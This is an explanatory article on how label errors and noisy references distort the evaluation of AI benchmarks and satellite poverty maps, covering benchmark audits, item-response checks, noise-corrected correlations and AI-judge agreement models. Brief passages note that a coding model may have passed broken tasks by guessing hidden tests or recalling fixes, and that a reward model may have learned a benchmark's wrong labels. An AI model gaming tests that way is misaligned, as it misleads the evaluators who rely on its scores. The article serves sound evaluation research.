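An expert can check a benchmark's answer key by working the questions again, whereas a survey team can't go back and watch what a family ate last March. But checking a whole benchmark can take a lot of expert time. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and a single problem in the hardest mathematics benchmarks takes a specialist hours or days. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) found errors in ten well-known test sets and showed that correcting them could change how models rank. Audits now take much less expert time because AI models can check the answers first and leave the doubtful cases to people.

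### FrontierMath and the ceiling on scores

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A model submits a short program, and a script checks the program's output against the answer key. The benchmark had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4, and Epoch originally estimated that 7 percent of them were faulty. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a new version, having corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These 147 problems were 42 percent of the original 350.

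Wrong keys put a ceiling on scores. Let $e$ be the share of faulty problems, $a$ the share of sound problems that a model solves, and $m$ the share of faulty problems on which its answer happens to match the key. Then

$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

FrontierMath's answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so $m$ should be small, although a model can still match the key if a problem is ambiguous and the model reads it the way the author did. With $m = 0$, a perfect model scores $1-e$, which is 62 percent in Tier 4, where Epoch corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems.

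GPT-5.2's scores allow a rough check. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that it scored 17 percent on the old Tier 4. Dividing by 0.62 gives 27 percent, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page lists 32 percent on the corrected version. The difference between 27 and 32 percent is about two of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private, and the 17 and 32 percent scores may come from different reasoning settings.

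Before the audit, the ceiling on FrontierMath scores was easy to mistake for a limit on models' ability. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) pooled the group's recorded runs on Tiers 1–3 and found that models had solved 57 percent of the problems at least once. It estimated that further runs would never raise this figure above 70 percent, allowed 10 percent for errors, and concluded that about 20 percent of the problems were probably out of reach. The audit found that 43 percent of the problems in those tiers were faulty, more than the 30 percent that models had seemed unable to solve.

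By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 87 percent on the corrected Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The best score on Tier 4 has since reached 100 percent. It is hard to tell how much of the June jump was progress, because the earlier scores were on uncorrected problems. A few months before, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 percent on the uncorrected Tiers 1–3. If none of that model's answers matched a faulty key, it had solved about 87 percent of the sound problems.

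Epoch AI found that the correction raised all scores but left the rankings similar. One would expect this if every model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key loses the same mark. Wrong keys would then shrink the gaps between models in proportion, without changing their order.

The work needed to correct a benchmark problem depends on where the error is. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch AI found a faulty grading script in one Tier 4 problem and a faulty problem statement in another. Epoch could correct the grading error by regrading the models' stored answers, which showed that five model versions had been right. The faulty statement meant that the models had answered a different question, so Epoch had to run them again, and it did so only for those that had scored above 10 percent. Evaluators who store every answer can correct grading errors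 without rerunning the models.

### SWE-bench Pro: rejecting good work and accepting bad

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench, with tests that the model can't see. In eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark to other developers but withdrew the recommendation after the audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

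An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before looking at the pipeline's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent.

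Most of the faults cause correct work to fail. Some tests require details that are not in the prompt. Some prompts leave out a requirement or point toward the wrong behaviour. In one task, the prompt showed lines that began with one space, but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the prompt exactly would fail.

Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The pipeline found this fault in 4.1 percent of the benchmark and the engineers found it in 9.4 percent, the largest disagreement between them. Both figures may be too low because the filter worked partly from records of failed attempts, and a bad fix that passes the test isn't recorded as a failure.

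The top score shows that models can also gain points from broken tasks. If 30 percent of tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no others scores 70 percent, so a score of 80.3 percent must include at least 10 points from broken tasks. The minimum is 7.7 points with the pipeline's count and 14.4 with the engineers'. Low-coverage tests could supply at most 4.1 points on the pipeline's count and 9.4 on the engineers', so the model must also have passed some tasks whose faults should make passing harder. It may have guessed what the hidden tests checked for. It may also have seen the original fix in its training data, a problem OpenAI had already found in the earlier SWE-bench Verified.

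The score is therefore a less precise measure of ability than it seems. The model may have solved anywhere from 72 percent of the sound tasks, if it passed every broken one, to all of them, if it passed as few broken ones as possible given its score. OpenAI uses such scores in deployment and safety decisions, where underestimating a model's ability has different consequences from overestimating it. Tests that reject good work can make a model look too weak to need stronger safeguards.

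The 30 percent estimate also leaves out any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, which nobody reviewed in depth. If one in ten of those tasks is broken, the total rises by six percentage points. Engineers could estimate the share of broken tasks by checking a random sample. If they checked 100 unflagged tasks and found nothing wrong, they could be about 95 percent confident that no more than 3 percent of the 445 were broken, which would add less than two points to the total.

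### Searching for errors in the pattern of answers

Some auditors start from the models' answers instead of the questions. Models that do well on the rest of the benchmark should answer a sound question correctly more often than models that do badly. Suppose ten strong and ten weak models answer a question with four options. This pattern holds if nine strong models and four weak ones match the answer key. But if only one strong model and four weak ones match it, the key may be wrong, with the strong models agreeing on the right answer and the weak ones guessing.

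In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) derive a test for faulty questions from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If that average captures everything about a model's ability, and answers are otherwise independent, success on one question can't be negatively correlated with success on another. They computed each question's average correlation with the others, flagged the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and asked experts to check them. On the benchmark with the most confirmed faults, the experts found problems in 42 of the 50 questions (84 percent).

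That figure measures how many of the flagged questions were faulty, but it doesn't show how many faulty questions the method missed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and none of the statistics that Truong and colleagues tried found all 88. Their expert also found 16 faulty questions that the earlier reviewers had missed.

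Many of GSM8K's faults were in the grading. One question asked for a total in dollars, and the grader accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". The safety benchmark AIR-Bench contained a request for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", slang for a woman. The request was supposed to test whether models would write a negative stereotype, but models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds did better.

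Correcting GSM8K moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place, a much bigger change than any that Epoch describes for FrontierMath. Leading models score close to the maximum on GSM8K, so a few questions can determine their ranking.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fit a curve to each question. If $\theta$ is a model's ability, the probability that it matches the key is

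$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ sets how steeply the curve rises. (This $a$ is unrelated to the one in the formula for FrontierMath.) Very weak models match the key with probability $c$, and arbitrarily strong ones with probability $d$. For a hard but sound question, $b$ is high and $d$ is still 1, because a strong enough model would get it right. Land and Bikel fit every question twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$, and flag it if the second curve fits better. That happens when models agree with the key less as they get stronger.

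They used the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks to flag 874 questions as suspicious. Excluding questions with no single best answer, 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious were mislabelled. Of all the flagged questions, 81 percent were either mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3 percent of the rest.

The method needs many models. When Land and Bikel reduced their panel to seven models, precision among the top 100 fell from 98 to 71 percent. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, which is more than most teams with a private safety test could run.

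### Hard questions that look mislabelled

A question that strong models get wrong may just be hard. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with wrong options designed to tempt non-experts. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of its 165 questions. For scoring, they assumed that all the answer keys were right, and they explain the six flags as cases where weak models guessed at random while stronger ones chose the same tempting wrong option. The method can't distinguish such cases from wrong keys using the models' answers alone, so it can produce a list of questions to review but not a list of corrections.

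Where people have checked every label in a benchmark, we can measure how often a question that every model gets wrong is mislabelled. Two separate teams have relabelled the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found 1,892 photographs that a set of 66 image classifiers all got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61 percent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 percent of the whole collection. Only 11 percent were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind that the builder of a hard test wants. All 66 classifiers failed on about one in five of the wrongly labelled photographs, but on only about one in sixty of the correctly labelled ones.

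This matters because developers often make a benchmark harder by keeping the questions that current models fail. In Guo's data, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of surviving photographs halved. Human checking seems to help. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear, single-object pictures from those that models had got wrong, and Guo found wrong labels in about 10 percent, no more than in ImageNet itself. In ImageNet-Hard, 32 percent of the pictures taken from ImageNet had no correct label, though rescoring models against the objects actually present moved none of the top ten by more than two places.

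The new labels for the photographs aren't a perfect standard either. The two teams agree on whether the original label was right for only 86 percent of the images. An auditor has to allow for errors in the new labels, just as the economists who checked survey answers against tax records had to allow for errors in those records.

### Models that have learned the wrong answers

Searching for patterns also relies on stronger models being closer to the truth. But a model trained on a benchmark's wrong labels may reproduce them. Land and Bikel found what may be an example among *reward models*, which developers train to score replies as human raters would and then use to train other models. On questions where their method had flagged the answer key as wrong, most reward models matched the key 38 percent of the time, while Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched it 78 percent of the time.

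If one label in ten is wrong, that difference alone accounts for four points on the benchmark. Skywork's developers trained the model on 40 million pairs of replies drawn from public data, which may have included the flagged questions. They may also have tuned it, directly or indirectly, to do well on these benchmarks. Land and Bikel can't tell which, because the training data aren't public, and a model might follow a benchmark's mistaken labelling rule for some other reason. Still, the check takes little work for an evaluator who already has a list of known errors. If a model matches those errors much more often than its peers do, it deserves a closer look before anyone trusts its score.

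The error is still visible with one such model among 114. If most strong models had learned the same wrong answer, the curve for that question would rise normally and nobody would flag it. Land and Bikel had to leave out 1,685 questions on which every generative model gave the same answer, because unanimous answers contain no information about ability. They checked by hand the 27 where all those models disagreed with the key. On most of the others, every model agreed with the key, so a mistake that all the models share could go unnoticed.

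Their accuracy figures have a related weakness, because they depend on GPT-5.4's judgments of which flags were right, based on arguments from several strong models. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel hardly changed the ranking of suspect labels. But if strong models share an error, it would both cause a false flag and help confirm it.

### Why few of these errors are classical

Benchmark answers are usually right or wrong, and errors in yes/no labels can't be classical. The closest thing to harmless noise is a random swap. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) shows that swapping a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels at random multiplies the gap between two measures of the same model's performance by $1 - 2\epsilon$ on average. This factor is Youden's J for a label with equal false positive and false negative rates. Errors that depend on the model's score can instead make the gap larger.

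Most of the errors that auditors find come from a rule, a template or a grader that makes the same mistake repeatedly, so few are random label swaps.

| Fault | Example | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Software misread a Thai numeral, leaving no correct option | Yes/no misclassification; differential if some models trained on the key |
| Grader rejects a format | "$7.00" instead of "$7" | Differential: depends on a model's writing habits |
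| Strict tests or incomplete prompt | One space in the prompt, two in the tests | Misclassification that fails good work; differential if some models remember the original fix |
| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete fix passes | Misclassification that passes bad work; differential if some models leave more work unfinished |
| Ambiguous question | A "bird" who runs a company | Differential: favours one reading |
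| Mistake copied from an older benchmark | GSM8K errors in later test sets | Errors correlated across benchmarks |

A template can produce such errors, as it does in RM-Bench, a test for reward models. Some of the test's questions pair a short reply, labeled as better, with a long, detailed reply into which the test's makers inserted mistakes. Land and Bikel flagged 32 percent of the questions in the hardest chat subset. They argue that the short reply can be so much less useful that the long one is better despite its mistakes. These errors would raise the score of a reward model that favors short replies, and averaging over more questions from the same template wouldn't remove the advantage.

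Automated grading can favour particular models too. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges' grades for the same answers to olympiad mathematics problems. On the hardest problems, the older judge scored one model 12 points lower than the newer judge did, and another model 4 points higher. Mathematicians examined 100 of the disagreements and found that the benchmark was at fault in 14, usually because the reference answer was wrong or incomplete, even though a mathematician had already gone through the whole set twice to clean it. Checking where judges disagree is therefore another way to find wrong labels.

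Safety benchmarks may have more faults than most other benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran an AI auditor on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The auditor flagged major faults in 25.7 percent of all tasks, 13.2 percent of mathematics tasks and 42.2 percent of safety and alignment tasks. About half of the problems it flagged in the safety and alignment tasks were with grading, such as unreliable AI judges and incomplete scoring rules.

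The auditor also makes mistakes. On three sets of tasks whose faults others had already listed, it found between 63 and 83 percent of those faults, and between 41 and 58 percent of its reports matched a listed fault. Some of the unmatched reports were real faults that the lists had missed. None of the three sets came from a safety benchmark, where the right label is often harder to determine, so the 42.2 percent figure could be much too high or much too low.

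## Scoring a model against a noisy reference

Map-makers can't correct an old survey the way auditors correct an answer key. If a satellite map explains only 30 percent of the variation in a survey, the rest may come from errors in the map, the survey or both. If researchers have two separate measurements of each place, they can still estimate how well the map would have scored against the true values.

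### Two measurements of one field

Lobell and colleagues (2021), in *Twice Is Nice*, set out the method for satellite estimates of crop yields and household consumption. Let $S$ be the satellite estimate for a field and $Y$ the field's true yield. The researchers measure each field twice on the ground, with classical error both times:

$$G_1 = Y + u_1, \qquad G_2 = Y + u_2$$

The two errors must be unrelated to each other and to $S$. Noise then drops out of every covariance, so $S$ has the same covariance with either ground measure as it has with the truth, and $\operatorname{cov}(G_1,G_2) = \operatorname{var}(Y)$. Writing $\sigma$ for standard deviations, the correlations are

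$$r(S,G_1)\,r(S,G_2) = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(S,Y)^2}{\sigma_S^2\,\sigma_{G_1}\sigma_{G_2}}, \qquad r(G_1,G_2) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_{G_1}\sigma_{G_2}}$$

Dividing the first by the second removes $\sigma_{G_1}$ and $\sigma_{G_2}$, the only terms that contain the noise:

$$r^2(S,Y) = \frac{r(S,G_1)\times r(S,G_2)}{r(G_1,G_2)}$$

We can compute every term on the right-hand side of the formula from data. The formula compares how well the satellite estimates agree with the ground measures to how well the ground measures agree with each other.

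In Mali, researchers had satellite estimates for 557 sorghum fields. One ground measure was the farmer's own report. The other was a *crop-cut*, in which workers harvest and weigh the grain from a small patch of the field. The satellite estimates had an r² of 0.07 with the farmers' reports and 0.20 with the crop-cuts, which looks poor. But the reports and the crop-cuts had a correlation of only 0.32 with each other. Taking square roots to turn the first two figures into correlations gives

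$$\frac{0.265 \times 0.447}{0.32} = 0.37$$

The satellite's r² with true yields, 0.37, is therefore nearly twice the higher raw figure, 0.20. Under classical error, each raw r² is the true r² multiplied by the reliability of the ground measure, so reliability is 0.07/0.37, or 0.19, for the farmers' reports and 0.20/0.37, or 0.54, for the crop-cuts.

Farmers tend to overstate small harvests and understate large ones, which casts doubt on the assumption of classical error, but the formula can still work with this kind of compression. If a farmer's report is $0.8Y + u_1$, the factor 0.8 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Lobell and colleagues also checked by simulation that the formula works when the satellite estimates are smoother than the truth, which is likely when a satellite detects leaves and stalks but not grain.

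The correction is small when the ground measures are good. In Nepal, two crop-cuts in each of 147 wheat fields had a correlation of 0.93, and the correction raised the model's r² only to 0.45, from 0.41 against one crop-cut and 0.43 against the other.

### Checking the correction in Uganda

In Uganda, Lobell and colleagues could compare the corrected score with something close to the truth, because the research team had harvested some maize fields completely. The satellite estimates had an r² of 0.56 with the full harvests. The corrected score, which relied only on small crop-cuts, was 0.52.

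This result depends on an adjustment for how close together the crop-cuts were. Lobell and colleagues had cut one 8-by-8-metre square in each field and weighed its four quarters separately. Yields in adjacent quarters had a correlation of 0.71, but adjacent quarters have similar soil, so two cuts in random parts of the field would have agreed less. Data from an earlier season suggested that being adjacent raises the correlation by 0.29, so they used 0.42. Dividing by 0.71 would have given a corrected r² of 0.31. When they instead paired crop-cuts with farmers' reports, which they had for only 43 fields, the corrected r² was above 0.8, with a wide margin of error.

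Some error is expected with so few fields. In 1,000 simulated data sets, the corrected r² was right on average at every sample size, but its median error was about 0.10 with 20 fields and fell below 0.05 with more than about 100. The correction is least stable when the two ground measures are only weakly correlated, because it divides by a small number. If all 557 fields in Mali had both measures, the correlation of 0.32 between them has a standard error of about 0.04. With that uncertainty alone, the corrected r² could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.48.

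Researchers who take several ground measurements usually average them before comparing them with satellite estimates, which makes the correction impossible. Lobell and colleagues recommend keeping the measurements separate, and prefer two crop-cuts of 2 by 2 metres to one of 4 by 4.

### Splitting a survey in half

A researcher can get two measures of consumption from one survey. Lobell and colleagues used two years of World Bank survey data from each of three countries. They trained a model on 60 percent of the clusters to predict average consumption from night-time brightness. In each remaining cluster, they randomly split the households into two halves and used the average consumption of each half as $G_1$ and $G_2$.

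The corrected r² exceeded the ordinary r² by a mean of 0.2 and a median of 0.16. In Ethiopia the corrected r² stayed low because night-time brightness had almost no relationship with consumption there, so the numerator being divided was close to zero.

An increase of 0.2 is about as large as the gap between satellite scores for assets and for consumption in many countries, so much of that gap may come from noise in the labels, as Agrilinks suspected. Some of the noise comes from sample size, since the consumption surveys averaged 10 households per cluster and the asset surveys averaged 25. Without a correction, a comparison of the two kinds of map partly reflects this difference in sample size.

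### Errors that both halves share

Splitting a survey reveals the noise from interviewing a few households instead of the whole village. It can't reveal a mistake that the questionnaire causes in every household. Suppose each half of the survey records

$$G_j = Y + B + u_j$$

where $B$ is the questionnaire's bias in that village. The covariance between the halves is now $\operatorname{var}(Y+B)$, and the formula gives $r^2(S,\,Y+B)$. This is how well the map predicts what the same questionnaire would record if interviewers visited every household.

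The corrected score can be too low or too high. Suppose $Y$ has a variance of 1 and $B$, which is independent of $Y$, has a variance of 0.3. If a map has a true r² of 0.6 and its estimates are unrelated to $B$, its corrected score is 0.6/1.3, or 0.46. Lobell and colleagues warn about this case and think it plausible for both yields and consumption. But if a model predicts $Y+B$ perfectly, its corrected score is 1, while its true r² is only 1/1.3, or 0.77.

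A model can easily learn the bias if its training labels come from the same survey as its test labels. In the Tanzanian experiment, recall questionnaires missed more consumption in households with more adults. If large households live in compounds that are visible from space, a model trained on recall data will learn to underestimate consumption in villages with many such compounds. Its estimates will then repeat the survey's errors in the test villages.

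Using a different method for each measure helps. The Tanzanian researchers had recall and diary data from the same villages, so they could have used one as $G_1$ and the other as $G_2$. The formula would then remove any error that affected only one method, but leave errors common to both, such as those caused by people concealing purchases from every interviewer.

### Scoring a map against its own survey

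Small-area models create a further problem because they often use the direct estimates as inputs. A map that repeated each district's direct estimate would match those estimates perfectly, including their noise. Dong and Li (2026) point out in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators* that scoring against direct estimates from the same sample systematically favours models that fit the noise.

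Holding back part of the survey for testing only partly solves this problem. Dong and Li randomly divide the households in each cluster into several parts, fit the model without one part, and compare its estimates with direct estimates from the part left out. But every part contains the same clusters. If the survey happened to select unusually rich villages in a district, the district looks rich in both the training and the test data. Dong and Li prove that this biases comparisons between models, and that no one can calculate the bias without the true values. They can put an upper limit on the bias, and they rank one model above another only if the difference in scores exceeds that limit.

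Another common test is to withhold a whole district's survey data and have the model predict the district's value. This measures how well a model extrapolates to places with no survey data. A model that extrapolates well may be worse at improving a noisy estimate for a district that has data, and Dong and Li show that the test can reverse the correct ranking of models.

With two independent surveys, these problems disappear. If one survey supplies the training data and the other the reference, the map's true mean squared error is

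$$\text{average of } (S-G)^2 \;-\; \text{sampling variance of } G$$

Suppose a wealth map's typical (root-mean-square) gap from a survey is 10 points, and the survey averages have a standard error of 3 points, as in the earlier example with 25 households per village. The map's own typical error is $\sqrt{100-9}$, or 9.5 points. With three households per village and a standard error of 8.7, the same map would appear to be off by 12.9 points. If true village wealth has a standard deviation of 20 points, the map's R-squared would be 0.77 against the truth, 0.76 against the 25-household survey and 0.65 against the three-household survey.

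Many analysts have no second survey, and some have no household data because statistical agencies often release only area averages. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (Kawano et al., 2026) studies a way to make two measures out of one average. If the average $G$ has normally distributed error with a known variance $v$, the analyst draws random noise $w$ with the same variance and computes $G+w$ and $G-w$. Their errors have a covariance of $v - v = 0$, so the analyst can fit the model to one and test it on the other. Each measure is noisier than the original, and the method fails if the agency's figure for $v$ is wrong.

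### The Mexican test

If random noise in the reference is unrelated to every map, it multiplies each map's r² by the same reliability, so it shouldn't change the maps' ranking except by chance. Yet the usual scoring method has led to wrong recommendations about which map to use.

In *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning*, Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez (2023) treated a large Mexican household survey from 2015 as a census. The chapter *Poverty Mapping in Off-Census Years* in the World Bank's guidelines describes an earlier version of the experiment, with 3.9 million households in 1,865 municipalities. The researchers drew 500 samples from the Mexican survey, each similar to an ordinary living-standards survey. They made poverty maps from every sample by several methods and compared them with the poverty rates in the full data. Using many samples let them distinguish bias,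 which recurs across samples, from random scatter, which averages out.

They found that scoring maps against direct estimates "yields incorrect information for choosing" among methods. The World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?*, by the same researchers, attributes this partly to r², which doesn't penalize a map whose poverty rates are systematically too high or too low. Suppose true poverty rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. One map is exactly 10 points too high everywhere, and another is right on average with random errors of 5 points. The first has an r² of 1 and the second an r² of 0.9, although the first map's typical error is twice as large. The two-measure correction doesn't help, because it is also built from correlations.

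A constant error of 10 points would still put places in the right order, but the errors in Mexico varied. In the journal version, under the same title, Corral, Henderson and Segovia (2025) report that machine learning gave more biased estimates than traditional methods using the same input data, especially for the poorest areas. They also found that modern maps, made from satellite-type data, did worse than traditional maps, mostly because such data predict poverty poorly.

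The case against machine learning itself is weaker than the case against the usual scoring. In the earlier version of the experiment, XGBoost, a popular algorithm that combines many small decision trees, gave unbiased estimates when it had census averages as inputs, and its errors were comparable to those of the best traditional method. The 2023 paper also found that machine learning could rival traditional maps. In all the versions, publicly available satellite-type data alone gave disappointing results.

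The experiment leaves out errors in reported income. The "true" poverty rates come from incomes that households reported to interviewers, so the 500 samples differ from them only through sampling. If households under-reported their incomes, the samples and the "true" rates both contain that error.

### Tests against full censuses

In *Improving Estimates of Mean Welfare and Uncertainty in Developing Countries*, Merfeld, Dang and Newhouse (2025) ran a similar test with census data from seven countries in Africa and Asia. They drew 100 samples in each country, combined them with satellite-derived data, and compared the resulting maps with census values. XGBoost's estimates had an average correlation of 0.885 with the census, compared with 0.829 for the standard linear model. XGBoost also had a lower mean squared error (0.096 against 0.135), so here the higher correlation did not come with a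 larger bias.

This result may not contradict the Mexican one, because the tests differed. Merfeld and colleagues gave every method the same satellite-derived data, while the traditional methods in Mexico could also use census data. Merfeld's team mostly mapped assets, while the Mexican study mapped income poverty. A method can also have more bias than another but a smaller total error if its estimates vary less from sample to sample.

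They did map poverty in Malawi and Tanzania, but the censuses there didn't collect data on spending. They therefore used a household survey to predict each census household's spending from its assets, and treated these predictions as the truth. A map that captures assets well will score well against this benchmark even where assets are a poor guide to spending.

van der Weide, Blankespoor and colleagues (2024), in *How accurate is a poverty map based on remote sensing data?*, had to make a similar compromise. They made one poverty map of Malawi from a 2010–11 survey and the 2008 census, and another from the same survey and satellite data. The maps showed the same broad pattern, with marked differences in some places. Since both maps depend on one survey, any bias in its consumption figures would appear in both and make them agree more than they should. The comparison tests whether satellite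 data can replace a census, which is a narrower question than whether either map is right.

Even when a census records incomes, evaluators can reach different conclusions because they set up the models differently. *Evaluating alternative approaches to small area estimation of poverty* (Dang, Do and colleagues, 2025), a draft conference paper, uses census data from Mexico and Brazil that include labour income. Surveys give each household a weight for the number of households it represents. In Mexico, where a few municipalities are enormous, using these weights without rescaling let the largest places dominate the fitted model and greatly reduced its accuracy. The loss was much larger for some methods than for others. Dang and colleagues think the handling of weights is a major reason earlier studies disagreed about which method is best. By comparison, leaving out all household-level predictors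 in Mexico lowered the rank correlation with the census only from 0.956 to 0.954.

Testing against a census also shows how accuracy falls in areas the survey didn't cover. When Merfeld and colleagues estimated wealth with XGBoost, their margins of error contained the census value 91.8 percent of the time in areas with surveyed households, but only 83.3 percent elsewhere. Scoring against direct estimates can't detect this drop, because an area without surveyed households has no direct estimate. According to the review *Poverty Mapping: Data, Models and Applications* (2026), studies still follow no common protocol for evaluating poverty maps, and r² and similar measures remain widespread.

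### Two raters and an AI judge

AI evaluators rarely have anything like a census, but they can often get two ratings of the same reply. Suppose two people and an AI judge each score 300 replies for harmfulness. The judge's scores correlate at 0.6 with each person's, and the two people's scores correlate at 0.5 with each other. The judge's r² with either person is 0.36, and dividing that by the 0.5 correlation between the two people gives a corrected r² of 0.72.

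The judge agrees with each rater more than the raters agree with each other. It may be less noisy than they are, or it may have picked up the habits of similar people whose ratings its developers trained it on. Raters who follow the same written standard also share any errors it causes, just as households that answer the same questionnaire do. The 0.72 therefore measures how well the judge predicts the average opinion of many such raters, which may differ from the verdict competent people would reach with more time. Evaluators who store only the average rating or the majority vote can't do this calculation.

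The formula also works for yes/no labels, provided the raters' errors are independent given the true answer. Each label's covariance with anything else is then multiplied by its Youden's J, which cancels as the compression factor did for the farmers. But safety testers who use yes/no verdicts usually want to know the model's failure rate and how often each judge is wrong, as well as the correlation.

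### Inferring accuracy from agreement

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this in 1979, for doctors who disagree about the same patients. In the *Dawid–Skene model*, a share $\pi$ of the replies is really harmful. Judge $j$ flags harmful replies with probability $t_j$, its true-positive rate, and acceptable ones with probability $f_j$, its false-positive rate. The model assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. The probability that three judges all flag a reply is then

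$$\pi\,t_1t_2t_3 + (1-\pi)\,f_1f_2f_3$$

and the other combinations of verdicts have similar formulas. A computer finds the rates that best explain how often each combination occurs. It starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and calculates each judge's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to work out how likely each reply is to be harmful, giving more weight to judges that seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

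Two judges aren't enough, because the frequencies of their four possible combinations of verdicts add up to 1, which leaves three independent numbers for estimating five unknowns. Three judges provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. The analyst must also assume that the judges do better than chance, because otherwise the data fit equally well with "harmful" and "acceptable" swapped.

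The calculation is easy to follow when half the replies are harmful and each judge is equally accurate on both kinds. If two judges agree on a share $a_{12}$ of the replies, then $2a_{12}-1 = J_1J_2$, the product of their Youden's Js. With three judges,

$$J_1^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

This is the two-measure correction again, with the first judge in place of the satellite. It lets us estimate each judge's accuracy without knowing the correct label for any reply. If every pair of judges agrees on 82 percent of replies, each $J$ is 0.8 and each judge is right 90 percent of the time.

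### Judges that make the same mistakes

The same 82 percent agreement can come from worse judges. Suppose all three are wrong together on one reply in ten, and on the rest each makes independent mistakes one time in nine. Each is then right only 80 percent of the time, but every pair still agrees on 82 percent of replies. Dawid–Skene would again estimate their accuracy at 90 percent. It would also fit the data perfectly, so the analyst could not detect the error from the fit.

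*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI models make the same mistakes. It uses the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

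Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for company and architecture. An evaluator who picks the most accurate judges for a panel may therefore get judges whose errors are especially correlated.

These figures probably overstate how much the models have in common. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than if they chose at random. Wrong answer keys also inflate agreement, because two models that both answer a question correctly count as making the same mistake if its key is wrong. If 5 percent of the keys were wrong, half of the errors recorded for a model scoring 90 percent could be correct answers. The share would be smaller for weaker models, so wrong keys might also explain part of the link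 between accuracy and shared errors.

The third data set has a related weakness. Kim and colleagues asked 20 models to rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and treated the difference between each model's rating and a human rating as the model's error. If the human rating is too high, every model appears to rate that résumé too low, so noise in the human ratings makes the models' errors look correlated.

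Dawid–Skene fails even with unrelated judges if some replies are hard for all of them. Kim and colleagues also tested the effect on scores by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes.

In a safety test, the most dangerous error judges can share is failing to recognize one kind of harmful reply. Suppose 10 percent of a model's replies are harmful, and 40 percent of those are disguised, for example as fiction. Every judge catches 95 percent of the obvious harmful replies but flags disguised ones only as often as acceptable ones, 2 percent of the time. Dawid–Skene would estimate a failure rate of 6 percent instead of the true 10 percent, and a true-positive rate for each judge of 95 percent instead of about 58 percent.

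With four or more judges, the data contain more numbers than unknowns, so an analyst can check whether the judges' mistakes look independent. This check can reveal that two judges tend to make the same errors, but it can't reveal the disguised replies, because the verdicts look exactly as they would if those replies were acceptable. Adding more such judges doesn't change this. People would have to read some of the replies that every judge passed. With three judges, about 4% of the replies that all of them passed would be harmful.

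## Estimating programme effects from predicted poverty

Surveying every village in a trial is expensive, so many economists estimate a programme's effect from predictions. They use a model trained on satellite images or phone records to predict living standards in places with and without the programme, then compare the averages. Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, reviewed leading economics journals from 2015 to 2024 and found this procedure in half of the papers that used remotely sensed outcomes. Even with an accurate model, this procedure usually underestimates the effect.

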